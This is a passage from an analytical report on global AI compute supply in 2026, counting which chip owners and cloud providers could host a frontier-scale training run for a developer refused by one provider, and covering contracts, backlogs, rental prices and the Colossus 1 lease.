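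The November data covers more sites than the table with owners and users. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), which reproduces Epoch AI's data, lists 76 sites operating on November 18 and 20 under construction. The 46 operating sites counted above, including those that depend on projections, hold about 12 million H100e. At 1,000 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt, they would need 10 to 12 gigawatts, while the full list of 99 sites at the end of November had 15.7 gigawatts. If the other 4 to 6 gigawatts were spread over the roughly 30 remaining operating sites, those sites would average around 150,000 H100e each. The number of sites above the highest threshold is therefore probably higher than 28, perhaps by ten or more. Many of the extra sites may belong to the same large owners, but some could add a new host.

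Most of the world's chips are missing from this data. Epoch AI estimates that its table covered 26 percent of world capacity in March 2026. Google has the most sites in the table, but even its listed capacity was less than a fifth of its fleet at that date. Any estimate of who owns the rest has to start from chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The shares below are its estimate for each owner divided by that total.

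| Owner | H100e at end of 2025 | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | About 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else, including SpaceXAI and CoreWeave | About 4.8 million | 24% |

Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers together owned 71 percent of global AI computing capacity, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The latest estimate is almost a year old, and total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. More than half of the chips running in December 2026 may therefore have been sold after the period the estimates cover.

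An owner's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to the largest run it can host. Oracle had a fifth as much computing capacity as Google at the end of 2025, but its Abilene site is now 60 percent larger than Google's largest. Google has spread its chips over many medium-sized campuses, while Oracle built one very large site for one customer. A refused customer looking for a single cluster would learn more from the site table than from a ranking of owners by total capacity.

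The sales figures help limit how many large hosts the site table could have missed. "Everyone else" owned about 4.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which SpaceXAI had around 0.6 million. The remaining 4.2 million or so would be enough for at most 28 clusters of 150,000 H100e. The actual number is lower because those chips include the ones at CoreWeave's many sites, in national supercomputers and in hundreds of small clouds. The table could therefore have missed a few large hosts, but probably not dozens.

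### Which owners rent to outsiders

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all rent out AI chips as a regular business. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that renting is the main use of Oracle's chips. It describes Amazon, Microsoft and Google as almost certainly the three largest AI clouds, but these companies also need chips for themselves. Google uses its chips for its Gemini models, for search and advertising, and for cloud customers, and Epoch AI guesses that slightly under half go to Google DeepMind. Google has outside customers, including Anthropic, but the site table lists Google DeepMind as the owner of every Google site and names no users, so it does not show which of the large sites those customers can use.

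Meta and SpaceXAI built their largest sites mainly for their own models. Meta, which had no cloud division in early 2026, is the only user at all five of its operating sites and rents extra capacity from Google and CoreWeave. Tesla also uses its own cluster. SpaceXAI now rents to outsiders, with Anthropic as the listed user of Colossus 1, so it counts as a possible host. Companies that build only for themselves matter to the count mostly because they could start renting out capacity, as SpaceXAI did.

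Neoclouds rent nearly all their capacity to outside customers. *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* (Christian, 2026) counts 18 major neoclouds, of which CoreWeave is by far the largest, with 41 cloud regions in service. Lambda has 16, Nebius six and Crusoe five. Epoch AI's table lists CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Nscale as owners of large sites. It lists none for Nebius or Lambda, although they may own some of the sites added later in 2026.

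Governments back a growing number of owners. G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, which was due to reach 250,000 H100e on December 1, 2026 and two million by the start of 2028. HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned company, has announced up to 600,000 Blackwell GPUs, and South Korea's national program has announced 260,000. If these projects open on time, the number of hosts outside the United States will rise considerably. The machines at national laboratories are much smaller than those at the leading private sites. Pilz and colleagues found that El Capitan in California, the largest known public supercomputer in May 2025, had less than a quarter of the computing performance of Colossus.

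Alibaba is the only Chinese cloud in the site table, where it is listed as both owner and user of Zhangbei. It rents out GPUs, so a run of 30,000 H100e could in principle go there, but export controls and government policy make this a realistic choice for few American developers.

The last group consists of landlords, which supply buildings, power and cooling but not chips. They can therefore help a refused customer only if it brings its own chips. DayOne, QTS, STACK, Vantage, Stream and EdgeCore are landlords, and Epoch AI names no chip owner at any of their sites. A company can be a landlord at one site and a provider at another. Crusoe runs a cloud, but Microsoft will own the chips at the site Epoch AI calls the Crusoe Abilene Expansion.

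After removing landlords and owners that keep their chips to themselves, the count looks like this.

| Cluster size | Named owners with an operating site | Of these, owners that rent to outsiders | Added if projections held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 H100e | 6 | 5: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceXAI | CoreWeave, Fluidstack, G42 |
| 30,000 H100e | 12 | At least 9: the same five, plus Alibaba, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Nscale | G42 |
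| 10,000 H100e | At least 17 | At least 12: the same nine, plus Deutsche Telekom, Naver Cloud and Voltage Park | Many more |

The starting list for a frontier-scale run has five to eight providers, plus whoever owns the chips at Nusajaya and any hosts missing from the data. The provider that refused the customer is usually on the list, which leaves one fewer alternative. The list also counts owners with a suitable site whether or not another customer has already taken the space.

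### Why hundreds of providers shrink to a handful

A figure of five to eight may seem low given the size of the rental market. SemiAnalysis tracks 323 GPU cloud providers, up from 209 ten months earlier, according to *ClusterMAX 3.0*, the September edition of its rating of GPU clouds (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). The reviewers covered 77 providers and gave only 19 a medal (bronze or better). Another 15 received a "Participation Ribbon" for doing the bare minimum.

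SemiAnalysis gives CoreWeave and Nebius its top rating, platinum. Google and Oracle have gold, and Microsoft's Azure, Lambda, Firmus, TensorWave and GMI have silver. Crusoe fell to bronze. A bronze provider meets SemiAnalysis's minimum criteria, and a silver provider offers adequate service, though SemiAnalysis says some users will still refuse to consider it.

These ratings don't show which providers could host a large run. The reviewers test managed clusters on things such as networking, storage, monitoring, security and support, and they write for a start-up founder who has never run a large fleet. A provider can be rated without having 150,000 H100e in one place. Of the ten providers just named, Google, Oracle and Microsoft each have an observed site that large, and CoreWeave has one if the projections held. Epoch AI's table shows no site of any size where Nebius, Lambda, Firmus, TensorWave,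 GMI or Crusoe owns the chips. Fluidstack may have one of the larger rental sites in the world, but SemiAnalysis lists it as "Unavailable".

A developer with its own engineers may care less about a provider's dashboard than a start-up does, but it can't ignore quality completely, since chips fail during any large run and somebody has to replace them. Still, the number of medals is at best loosely related to the number of frontier-scale hosts, so 19 is not a sound estimate of how many such hosts exist.

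The main reason for the difference is that a few firms do most of the business. The previous edition, *ClusterMAX 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), rated 84 of the 209 providers it tracked, and those 84 accounted for 95 percent of the market by volume. The other 125 shared the remaining 5 percent, an average of 0.04 percent each. Adding another hundred firms of that size makes almost no difference to a customer that needs 150,000 H100e in one place.

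Money explains much of the concentration. A cluster of 150,000 H100e takes about 60,000 Blackwell GPUs. At $30,000 per GPU, a price Christian uses as an illustration, the chips cost about $1.8 billion, not counting the network, the building and the power supply. A cluster of 10,000 H100e needs only 4,000 GPUs, or $120 million. By Christian's figures, CoreWeave had raised more than $13 billion in two years, Lambda $2 billion in total, and Nebius and Crusoe about $1 billion each. Lambda would have had to spend nearly everything it had raised to buy the chips for one cluster of 150,000 H100e. Neoclouds can borrow more once a customer has signed a contract, but a small provider without a customer of that size has little chance of building a cluster this large.

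Power is just as hard to find. The larger cluster needs roughly 125 megawatts for its computing equipment, compared with about 8 for the smaller one. Building a new hyperscale data center takes two to four years. Many neoclouds avoided the wait by converting sites designed for cryptocurrency mining, which already had large grid connections, but the number of such sites is limited. Christian also says that Nvidia decides which clouds get its newest chips first, and that it has favoured neoclouds such as CoreWeave to keep the three largest clouds from dominating the market. This helps those neoclouds grow and presumably leaves other small providers waiting.

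Even a provider with a very large fleet may have no single cluster of 150,000 H100e, because providers spread their chips across locations. CoreWeave's, for example, are in 41 regions.

### Counting the same cluster more than once

Counting every company connected with a site would inflate the list of hosts. At Sines in Portugal, Start Campus runs the data center, Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them, so a list drawn from three press releases would show three hosts for one cluster. CoreWeave's Helios site also serves Microsoft, so the two companies count as one host there.

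Arrangements like this are common because hyperscalers cannot always build fast enough for their own customers. When Microsoft lacked GPUs for OpenAI, it leased them from CoreWeave and Lambda and supplied them through its own cloud. Christian says that Google has worked with CoreWeave in a similar way to meet OpenAI's computing needs. Leasing also leaves the neocloud, not the hyperscaler, owning the ageing chips if demand falls. Capacity can pass through several firms this way, and the final customer may see only the last one.

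Counting by chip owner, as the Compute Index also does, removes most of these duplicates, but the owner may not control access. CoreWeave owns the chips at Helios, for example, while Microsoft may decide who gets access for as long as its lease lasts. A customer can use a list of owners to count the separate clusters, but still has to find out whom to ask about each one.

### Announced chips and installed chips

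Much more cluster capacity is planned than exists. On July 1, 2026, the Compute Index listed 100,128 GPUs deployed, 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million announced in the Grace-Blackwell systems that Nvidia sells for the largest installations, so about 5 percent of the total was running. Of the older Hopper GPUs, 460,904 were deployed and 1,328 were being installed. Counting announcements would put HUMAIN and South Korea near the top of the list of hosts before either project had opened a cluster of the announced size.

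The figure of 5 percent is too pessimistic, though, because Air Street Press relies heavily on what companies disclose. In July 2026 the index still listed about 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 as "installing". They equal roughly 280,000 H100e, the capacity that Epoch AI had already recorded as operating there in October 2025. By April 2026 Epoch AI's figure had doubled. In the same data, Abilene had about 510,000 H100e in May, twice the capacity of all the Grace-Blackwell GPUs that the index counted as deployed worldwide.

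Where the two disagree about a site, Epoch AI's figures deserve more weight, since satellite images show cooling equipment that no company has mentioned in a press release. But the servers that equipment cools may not all be running, so Epoch AI's estimates could be too high.

Chip sales create a similar problem. Nvidia and other vendors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The finished servers can then take months to reach a data center and start running. Epoch AI's reference estimate for the end of 2025 assumes a delay of one quarter and puts 16 million H100e in operation out of 20 million sold, with the rest in storage, in transit or waiting for a data center to be ready.

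### Mistaking a campus for one network

Under Epoch AI's definition, the buildings of a site must be near each other but need not be networked together. Epoch AI warns that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster, even where all the servers are connected. Owners also divide sites among users. Colossus 2 has three users (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor), so a newcomer could not rent its 1.475 million H100e as one block.

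This uncertainty has a limited effect on the main result. If only a quarter of the chips at each owner's largest site shared a fast network, all six leading owners would still have a large enough cluster. The smallest would be Google's at Pryor, with about 159,000 H100e. If the share were smaller, owners would begin to drop out, starting with Google. The CoreWeave, Fluidstack and G42 sites have only 250,000 to 270,000 H100e each, so all three would fall below the threshold if each were split into two equal clusters.

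Landlords' campuses need even more care, because a site can qualify under the definition if its buildings share an operator, even when the chips inside belong to several companies. DayOne's campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia had 473 megawatts of IT power in late November, enough for one very large cluster or several medium-sized ones with different owners. Epoch AI names no owners or users there, so Nusajaya belongs on a list of sites to investigate until someone finds out who has the chips.

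### What the data misses, especially in China

Epoch AI looks hardest for large sites in the United States, where most of the capacity is. It thinks few sites anywhere are larger than those it has found, but says it may have missed a large one outside the United States. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that in July 2026 Epoch's data had more than 60 sites, only three of them in China. The smaller table, which lists owners and users, has one site in China.

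Estimates of China's total capacity vary widely. Pilz and colleagues found that it had 15 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. The first figure comes from a sample of known clusters, which may contain too many Chinese ones. The second comes from sales and leaves out smuggled chips. Researchers whom Epoch AI cites estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia GPUs into China in 2024, and the trade continued in 2025. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which count as the foreign owner's.

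If the sales figure is right, Chinese companies had about a million H100e at the end of 2025, enough for six or seven clusters of 150,000 if none were used for anything else. A large part of that capacity comes from Huawei chips, which may be slower in practice than their rated speed. A few frontier-scale clusters could well exist in China without appearing in Epoch AI's table. The older database can't be used to identify their owners, because it removes the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their sizes to one significant figure. An American developer can probably disregard these hosts, but they may be the most important ones for a Chinese developer that an American cloud has refused. The public data don't show how many of these hosts there are.

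## How much capacity is already sold

The five to eight providers with a large enough site have promised most of the space to other customers, often before finishing the building. How much capacity a refused customer can still get depends partly on how providers sell it, because the easiest contracts to get cover the smallest blocks.

### What each kind of contract can supply

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the rental market into contracts of under three months, three months to about three years, and four to five years.

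Many customers in the shortest segment rent on demand, starting and stopping by the hour at a posted price. Spot capacity is similar, except that the price changes and the provider can take the chips back at short notice. Much of this capacity is left over from longer contracts. It is fine for a small experiment, but a frontier-scale run would need a provider to have tens of thousands of connected chips idle and to leave them with one customer for months.

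Some providers also sell short reservations, such as Amazon's Capacity Blocks, which let a customer book a fixed number of chips for fixed dates. In 2025 Amazon limited each block to 64 servers (512 GPUs) and six months. Even with Blackwell GPUs, that is only about 1,300 H100e, less than a hundredth of what a run at today's frontier needs.

Start-ups and smaller AI developers mostly sign contracts of one to three years, and the large neoclouds prefer two- or three-year contracts to one-year contracts. An order of 4,000 Blackwell GPUs (10,000 H100e) is a plausible size for such a contract, but 12,000 (30,000 H100e) would be unusually large.

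The leading AI developers rent mainly through four- or five-year offtake agreements, which SemiAnalysis puts at 50 or 100 megawatts, sometimes more. A hundred megawatts is enough for about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell GPUs, or roughly 120,000 H100e, so only offtakes above 100 megawatts could supply the 150,000 H100e that a run at today's frontier needs. The developer usually has a say in the design of the storage and network, and tends to take the machines without the provider's software because its own engineers can get more out of them.

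The last column of this table is inferred from the typical size of each kind of contract.

| Type of rental | Usual length | Typical customers | Largest run it could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand and spot | Hours to weeks | Anyone | Well under 10,000 H100e |
| Short reserved block | Days to months | Anyone with a dated need | Well under 10,000 H100e |
| Mid-term contract | Three months to three years | Start-ups and smaller AI developers | 10,000 H100e, perhaps 30,000 |
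| Offtake agreement | Four or five years | Leading developers and hyperscalers | 150,000 H100e or more |

A developer that needs a very large cluster for three months may therefore have to sign for five years. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, July 2026) put the price of a GB300 at about $4.00 an hour on a fixed six-year contract. At that price, 60,000 GPUs cost about $500 million for 90 days and $10.5 billion for five years. A large developer can use the remaining years for later models and for answering users, but a smaller one may be unable to convince anyone that it will still be paying in year four.

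### Take-or-pay, prepayment and renewal

Most large contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. The provider earns as much from an idle chip as from a busy one, so it has no financial reason to look for a second customer, and usually no right to bring one in. Only the original customer can release the chips, and SemiAnalysis had heard of such customers subletting parts of their clusters in early 2026.

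Providers have also started asking for more money up front. Prepayments above 20 percent used to be unusual on contracts of four years or more, but developers were agreeing to them by the spring of 2026. By July, Nishball and his co-authors knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some of those wanted up to 100 percent of the contract's value in advance. They model a one-year rental of a GB300 at $6.75 an hour, or about $59,000 for the year, which is nearly twice the illustrative chip price of $30,000 used earlier. A neocloud paid in full in advance can buy the whole cluster with its customer's money. A refused customer with plenty of cash might get ahead of other buyers by prepaying, if the neocloud can get the chips and a building to house them.

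Chips seldom become available when a contract ends. Some customers have the right to renew before the provider may offer the chips to anyone else, and others agree a new contract. SemiAnalysis found that customers were renewing H100 contracts in early 2026 at the price they had agreed two or three years before, although the chips were by then a generation old. Some of these customers were AI developers, and their renewals kept those chips out of the market for shorter contracts.

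Oracle's experience was similar a few months later. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, saying that the company renewed or resold all the GPUs that came up for renewal between June and August 2026, at 20 percent above the old price. Most were at least four years old, so they predate the H100. This is good evidence of strong demand, but we can infer little from it about what happens when contracts for newer chips end, since few of those contracts have ended.

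### Why providers sell before they build

A neocloud that wants to build a large cluster needs a loan, a long-term customer and a data center, and has trouble getting any of them without the others. As Nishball and colleagues explain, lenders want to see a customer's contract. To win that contract, the neocloud must show that it can pay the deposits on the equipment, and it needs investors to do that. The investors and the data center's owner both want to see a customer and a lender.

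A five-year take-or-pay contract with a financially strong company solves most of this, because the lender can rely on that company's credit instead of the neocloud's. CoreWeave paid about 5.9 percent on part of an $8.5 billion loan supported by a contract with Meta, while its unsecured five-year bonds yielded about 10 percent. In one model of a typical project, raising the cost of borrowing from 5.62 to 10 percent cuts the pre-tax profit margin from 14.8 to 5.4 percent. A neocloud that builds before finding customers gives up most of its profit, if it can borrow at all, which is why so few large new clusters open without a tenant.

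Financing is another reason for hyperscalers to lease neocloud capacity and resell it. The neocloud gets a cheaper loan, and the hyperscaler earns part of the revenue without buying the hardware. When a hyperscaler refuses a customer, the refusal can therefore rule out the neocloud sites it has leased as well as its own. A developer without a strong credit rating may also need a guarantor before anyone will build for it. The guarantors are usually hyperscalers, so a developer refused by one can lose a possible guarantor as well as a possible host.

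### Nvidia's guarantees

Nvidia has begun to act as a guarantor too. It promises, usually for six years, to rent a neocloud's GPUs at prices agreed in advance if no one else does. In return, Nvidia takes a share of whatever the neocloud earns above those prices.

In an example from Nishball and colleagues, the guaranteed price for GB300s is $3.68 an hour in the first year, and the neocloud rents them to its customers for $6.75. If Nvidia's share is 40 percent, it gets $1.23 of the $3.07 difference and the neocloud keeps $5.52. The guaranteed price changes from year to year and averages $2.36 in this example, which they think is at the low end of what neoclouds will negotiate. If the neocloud finds no customers, Nvidia's payments cover the loan, but the owners make nothing or lose a little, so they still have a reason to fill the cluster.

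Under the paper's assumptions, a neocloud that rents by the year would earn an annual return of about 25 percent with the guarantee and 41 percent without it. But few lenders would finance the cluster without a guarantee or a long contract, so the 41 percent return is mostly theoretical.

The neocloud may rent to anyone, for any length of time. Nvidia wants buyers other than a few hyperscalers, several of which are developing competing chips, and it allocates new chips with the same aim. If the programme grows, a refused customer will be able to ask more hosts that don't depend on a contract with a hyperscaler. But Nvidia wants these clusters to serve many customers on short contracts, so the programme will probably produce many blocks of a few thousand GPUs before it produces one of 60,000. The neocloud still needs a data center, and Nvidia has started guaranteeing some of those leases as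 well.

### Large sites with a named user

Epoch AI's site table gives a rough idea of how much of the existing capacity is already taken. It lists at least one user at 18 of the 28 sites with 150,000 H100e or more, including those that depend on projections.

| Who uses the site | Sites | H100e | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named user, at an owner that rents to outsiders | 13 | 6.5 million | 61% |
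| Meta, at its own sites | 5 | 1.6 million | 15% |
| No user named | 10 | 2.5 million | 24% |

The capacity figures leave out QTS Cedar Rapids, whose size is unclear. Of the 16 sites that had passed the threshold on observed figures, 12 have a named user.

A named user isn't always an anchor tenant. Colossus 2 has three users, and Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of Microsoft's four sites, some of which Microsoft may keep for itself. So at most 13 sites have an outside anchor tenant.

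The ten sites without a named user are the first places to look for an unsold block, but they may well all be full. Seven belong to Google, which needs many of its chips itself. The other three are CoreWeave's Denton, DayOne's Nusajaya and QTS Cedar Rapids.

The clearest case of an anchor tenant is OpenAI at Oracle's Abilene campus. In September 2026 Magouyrk said that Oracle had delivered six of the campus's eight buildings, with 75 percent of the total capacity, to "the customer", and that GPT-6 Astra had been trained there. Even new large sites rarely stand empty. *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps* (Kovar, 2026) quotes Magouyrk explaining that a gigawatt site opens in phases over many quarters. At Abilene, customers now finish their acceptance checks on new capacity within 24 hours.

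OpenAI or Anthropic appears among the users at as many as 12 of the 13 rented sites. The exception is CoreWeave's Helios, where the named user is Microsoft. So if a provider cuts off Anthropic, the company can try to move the training run to another site where it already has chips, delaying whatever was running there. A third developer with similar ambitions has no other sites to move to, and would have to find space that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't taken.

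### What a backlog measures

Cloud companies report the value of signed contracts they have yet to fulfil. Accountants call this remaining performance obligations, and investors usually call it backlog.

| Company | Date | Backlog | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | End of September 2026 | $677 billion | About $390 billion a year before |
| Oracle | End of August 2026 | $664 billion | $455 billion a year before |
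| CoreWeave | End of September 2026 | About $132.5 billion | Just over $55 billion a year before |

The latest backlog figures are from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release, a press release by Oracle (2026), and EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). They aren't quite comparable, because Microsoft's figure covers all its commercial contracts, including office software, and Oracle also sells software and databases, though AI contracts account for much of its recent growth. CoreWeave's business is almost entirely renting out accelerators, so its backlog comes closest to measuring AI capacity.

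Most of this money is for capacity that doesn't exist yet, so these sums don't mean that every chip now running is taken. CoreWeave's backlog is about ten times the revenue it expects for 2026. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* (2026) reports that the company had contracted for about 3.7 gigawatts of power by the middle of the year but was using only 1.5. Oracle expects about half of its backlog to become revenue within 36 months, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of the company's September earnings call. The AI contracts that Oracle signed that summer, worth more than $30 billion, will bring in no revenue before June 2027, when its 2028 fiscal year starts.

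Adding the backlogs together would also count some capacity twice. When Microsoft leases a CoreWeave cluster and resells it, CoreWeave's backlog includes the rent Microsoft has promised, and Microsoft's backlog includes the rent the final customer has promised for the same cluster.

A backlog is more useful for judging the next few years. A refused customer might plan to wait for a new site, but a large backlog suggests that others have already reserved much of the coming capacity. CoreWeave's figures allow a rough estimate. In November 2025, CoreWeave (2025) told investors that it had contracted for 2.9 gigawatts of power and still had more than one gigawatt available to sell. The $55 billion backlog therefore covered at most 1.9 gigawatts, or about $29 billion per gigawatt. At the same rate, the $104 billion backlog of June 2026 would cover 3.6 of the 3.7 gigawatts under contract. Prices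 had risen, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. But customers committed more than $25 billion more early in the next quarter, so the spare gigawatt has probably been sold.

### From spare capacity to shortage

Capacity was easier to find for most of 2025. SemiAnalysis says providers had far more unsold GPUs then and competed on price to rent them out. Many people expected H100 rental prices to keep falling as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. CoreWeave's spare gigawatt dates from the same period, but much of it must have been power for future sites, since the company was running only about 590 megawatts at the time.

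According to SemiAnalysis, customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February 2026. Use of AI agents and open-weight models rose quickly that winter, and serving them took up chips that providers had expected to rent out cheaply. Memory prices jumped at about the same time, with contract prices for some types on course to reach four or five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters, so supply grew more slowly while demand grew faster.

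SemiAnalysis, which helps AI developers find GPUs, then tried to rent 64 H100s or H200s itself (an H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory). Half the providers it asked had sold out completely, and most said that no GPUs of that generation were about to come off contract. New Blackwell clusters had waiting times into June or July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes an even tighter market in March. Chiam, Xie and Wang asked every neocloud they knew for a small cluster and found everything "firmly locked up".

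SemiAnalysis also sells price data and advises lenders, so it has some interest in an active market, and it doesn't say how many providers it asked. Still, other evidence supports its account. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute, with outages, rationing* (2026), citing Wall Street Journal reporting, says CoreWeave raised prices by more than 20 percent in late 2025 and began requiring three-year contracts from smaller customers, who had previously signed for one year. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free up chips, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she spent much of her time looking for capacity available soon. A refused customer would therefore have had to bid against OpenAI for any large block that came free that spring.

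In 2025 capacity was short because there were too few data centers. In early 2026 the main limit was chip production, especially TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which most new AI chips use. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years because it must first build more factory space. By July, Nishball and colleagues also saw financing as a serious obstacle. These limits affect all customers, including those another provider has refused, but customers with existing contracts get new chips first.

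In September, Oracle said that demand was still growing faster than supply, even though it had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to customers since the end of May. Magouyrk put the utilization of its GPUs at 97.9 percent, probably meaning the share that customers were renting, not how hard the chips were working. If Oracle had two million H100e by then, about twice its total at the end of 2025, the remaining 2.1 percent would be about 42,000 H100e across all its sites, some of it presumably between customers or under repair. That isn't enough for a run at today's frontier, even if it were all in one building.

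### Rental prices from October 2025

Prices tell much the same story, but the published figures measure different things.

| Date | Chip | What the figure measures | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100 | One-year contracts | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | H100 | One-year contracts | $2.35 |
| 16 October 2026 | H100 | Completed rentals at neoclouds | $2.74 |
| 12–18 October 2026 | H100 | Median advertised on-demand price | $3.53 |
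| 28 November 2026 | H100 | Implied rental price | $2.95 |
| February 2026 | Blackwell | Spot price | $2.75 |
| April 2026 | Blackwell | Spot price | $4.08 |
| 28 November 2026 | B200 (a Blackwell GPU) | Implied rental price | $9.52 |

The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis, and the spot prices come from the Ornn Compute Price Index, as reported by The Decoder. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the November figures come from its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

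Only rows that use the same measure can safely be compared. One-year H100 contract prices rose by 38 percent in five months, and the Blackwell spot price rose by 48 percent in two months. The index of completed rentals rose another 4.6 percent in the 30 days to mid-October. Blackwell rents clearly went up a good deal between April and November too, but the apparent jump from $4.08 to $9.52 combines two unrelated series and may exaggerate the rise.

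The two October prices for the H100 differ by almost 30 percent, and both could be right. SemiAnalysis says providers leave on-demand prices unchanged for long periods, until too many chips are idle or none are left. Advertised prices therefore tend to lag the contract market, and possibly nobody is paying them. The median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, while the completed-rental index uses real transactions at neoclouds and gives more weight to those with higher volume. For its own index, SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 buyers, sellers and other participants each month about one-year contracts, takes the middle half of the answers, and checks them against deals it knows of.

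Customers who commit for longer also pay less, because they take on the risk that rents will fall. In July, a GB300 cost about $6.75 an hour in the first year of a series of one-year rentals, compared with $4.00 under the six-year contract.

Some of the November figures look odd. An H200 cost $6.88, more than twice as much as an H100, though both have the same peak speed. The H200's larger memory helps with answering users, which could explain part of the difference, but its price had also jumped 14.7 percent in a week, so a few rentals may be moving it. The B200 cost $3.81 per H100e, about 30 percent more than the H100. A year earlier, many people expected Blackwell to make computing cheaper and lower the price of older chips.

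None of these prices is an offer for a large block. The leading developers could afford 60,000 B200s at $9.52 an hour, which comes to about $1.2 billion for 90 days, but nobody lists that many connected GPUs at an hourly price. An order of that size would also push the price up long before the customer had filled it. Providers and developers negotiate large deals privately, so an index based on small rentals can miss a large block entirely, as with SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

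A rising index suggests that providers have little reason to hold chips back and that any block that becomes available will attract several bidders. A falling index is harder to interpret. The implied price of the B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, dropped 5.7 percent to $10.85 in the last full week of November. EconoTimes suggests that buyers may be expecting better supply. If so, the extra chips could arrive as thousands of small lots or a few large clusters, and only the large clusters would help a refused customer with a frontier-scale run.

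## How large blocks of capacity come free

Even in a sold-out market, a large block sometimes becomes available because a tenant leaves, an owner moves its own work to a newer site, or a building opens before anyone has signed for it. But many chips that look idle from outside aren't available for a newcomer to rent.

### Five kinds of idle capacity

The times in the last column are rough estimates based on the few known cases.

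| Kind of idle capacity | Who can release it | How soon a newcomer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsold | The provider | Days to weeks |
| Sold but unused | The customer that holds the contract | Weeks for a sublease, or after the notice period if the customer leaves |
| Used inefficiently by its owner | The owner, by moving or stopping its own work | One or two months after the owner decides |
| Delivered but without power | Nobody, until the electricity arrives | Months or longer |
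| Still being tested | The provider, usually for a customer that is already waiting | Rarely |

A newcomer can rent only unsold capacity in the usual way. To get chips under a take-or-pay contract, it has to negotiate with the customer that holds the contract. An owner that uses its chips poorly may not consider them spare.

Chips without power may be the largest group, since a fifth of the capacity sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (October 2026) described an allegation that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, although some of its sites had no electricity for them. A refused customer could use those racks only if it had a powered building of its own and Amazon agreed to part with them.

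Testing ties up chips only briefly, and the customer doing the checks is usually the one that has rented the building.

### The lease of Colossus 1

The best-documented case of a large block coming free is Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data center in Memphis. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX announced that Anthropic would use more than 300 megawatts there (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand*, 2026). Neoclouds had been turning away orders for 64 GPUs that spring. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* adds that the deal covered the entire site, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and that Anthropic would get them within the month. The site's capacity is 280,000 H100e, nearly twice what a run at today's frontier needs.

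Colossus 1 had not been on any list of capacity for rent. Its chips served xAI, the Grok developer that SpaceX had acquired earlier in the year. Axios quotes Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, a financial data firm, as saying the site had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into". By then xAI was working mainly from the newer Colossus 2. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and its AI business had lost about $2.5 billion from operations in the first quarter. Renting out the site gave SpaceX a large new source of revenue to show investors.

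Technical trouble also contributed. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays Bloomberg's finding that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. 卜, in *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*, adds from the same report that SpaceX had wanted to train one model across three campuses, but Colossus 1 was more than 10 miles from the other two and had ageing network equipment. It also mixed Hopper, Blackwell and older chips, so the slower chips held back the faster ones in a joint run.

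A refused customer that used only Colossus 1 would avoid the problem of distance but would still have to work with a mixture of chips. xAI very probably trained Grok-3 there, since Epoch AI records no chips at Colossus 2 until October 2025, eight months after Grok-3 came out. That run took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so the site can support one close to the current frontier. Anthropic, however, took the chips mainly to serve users. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* says the company raised the usage limits on its Claude products as a result, and Tom's Hardware also describes the site as better suited to answering users than to training.

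### Price and length of the lease

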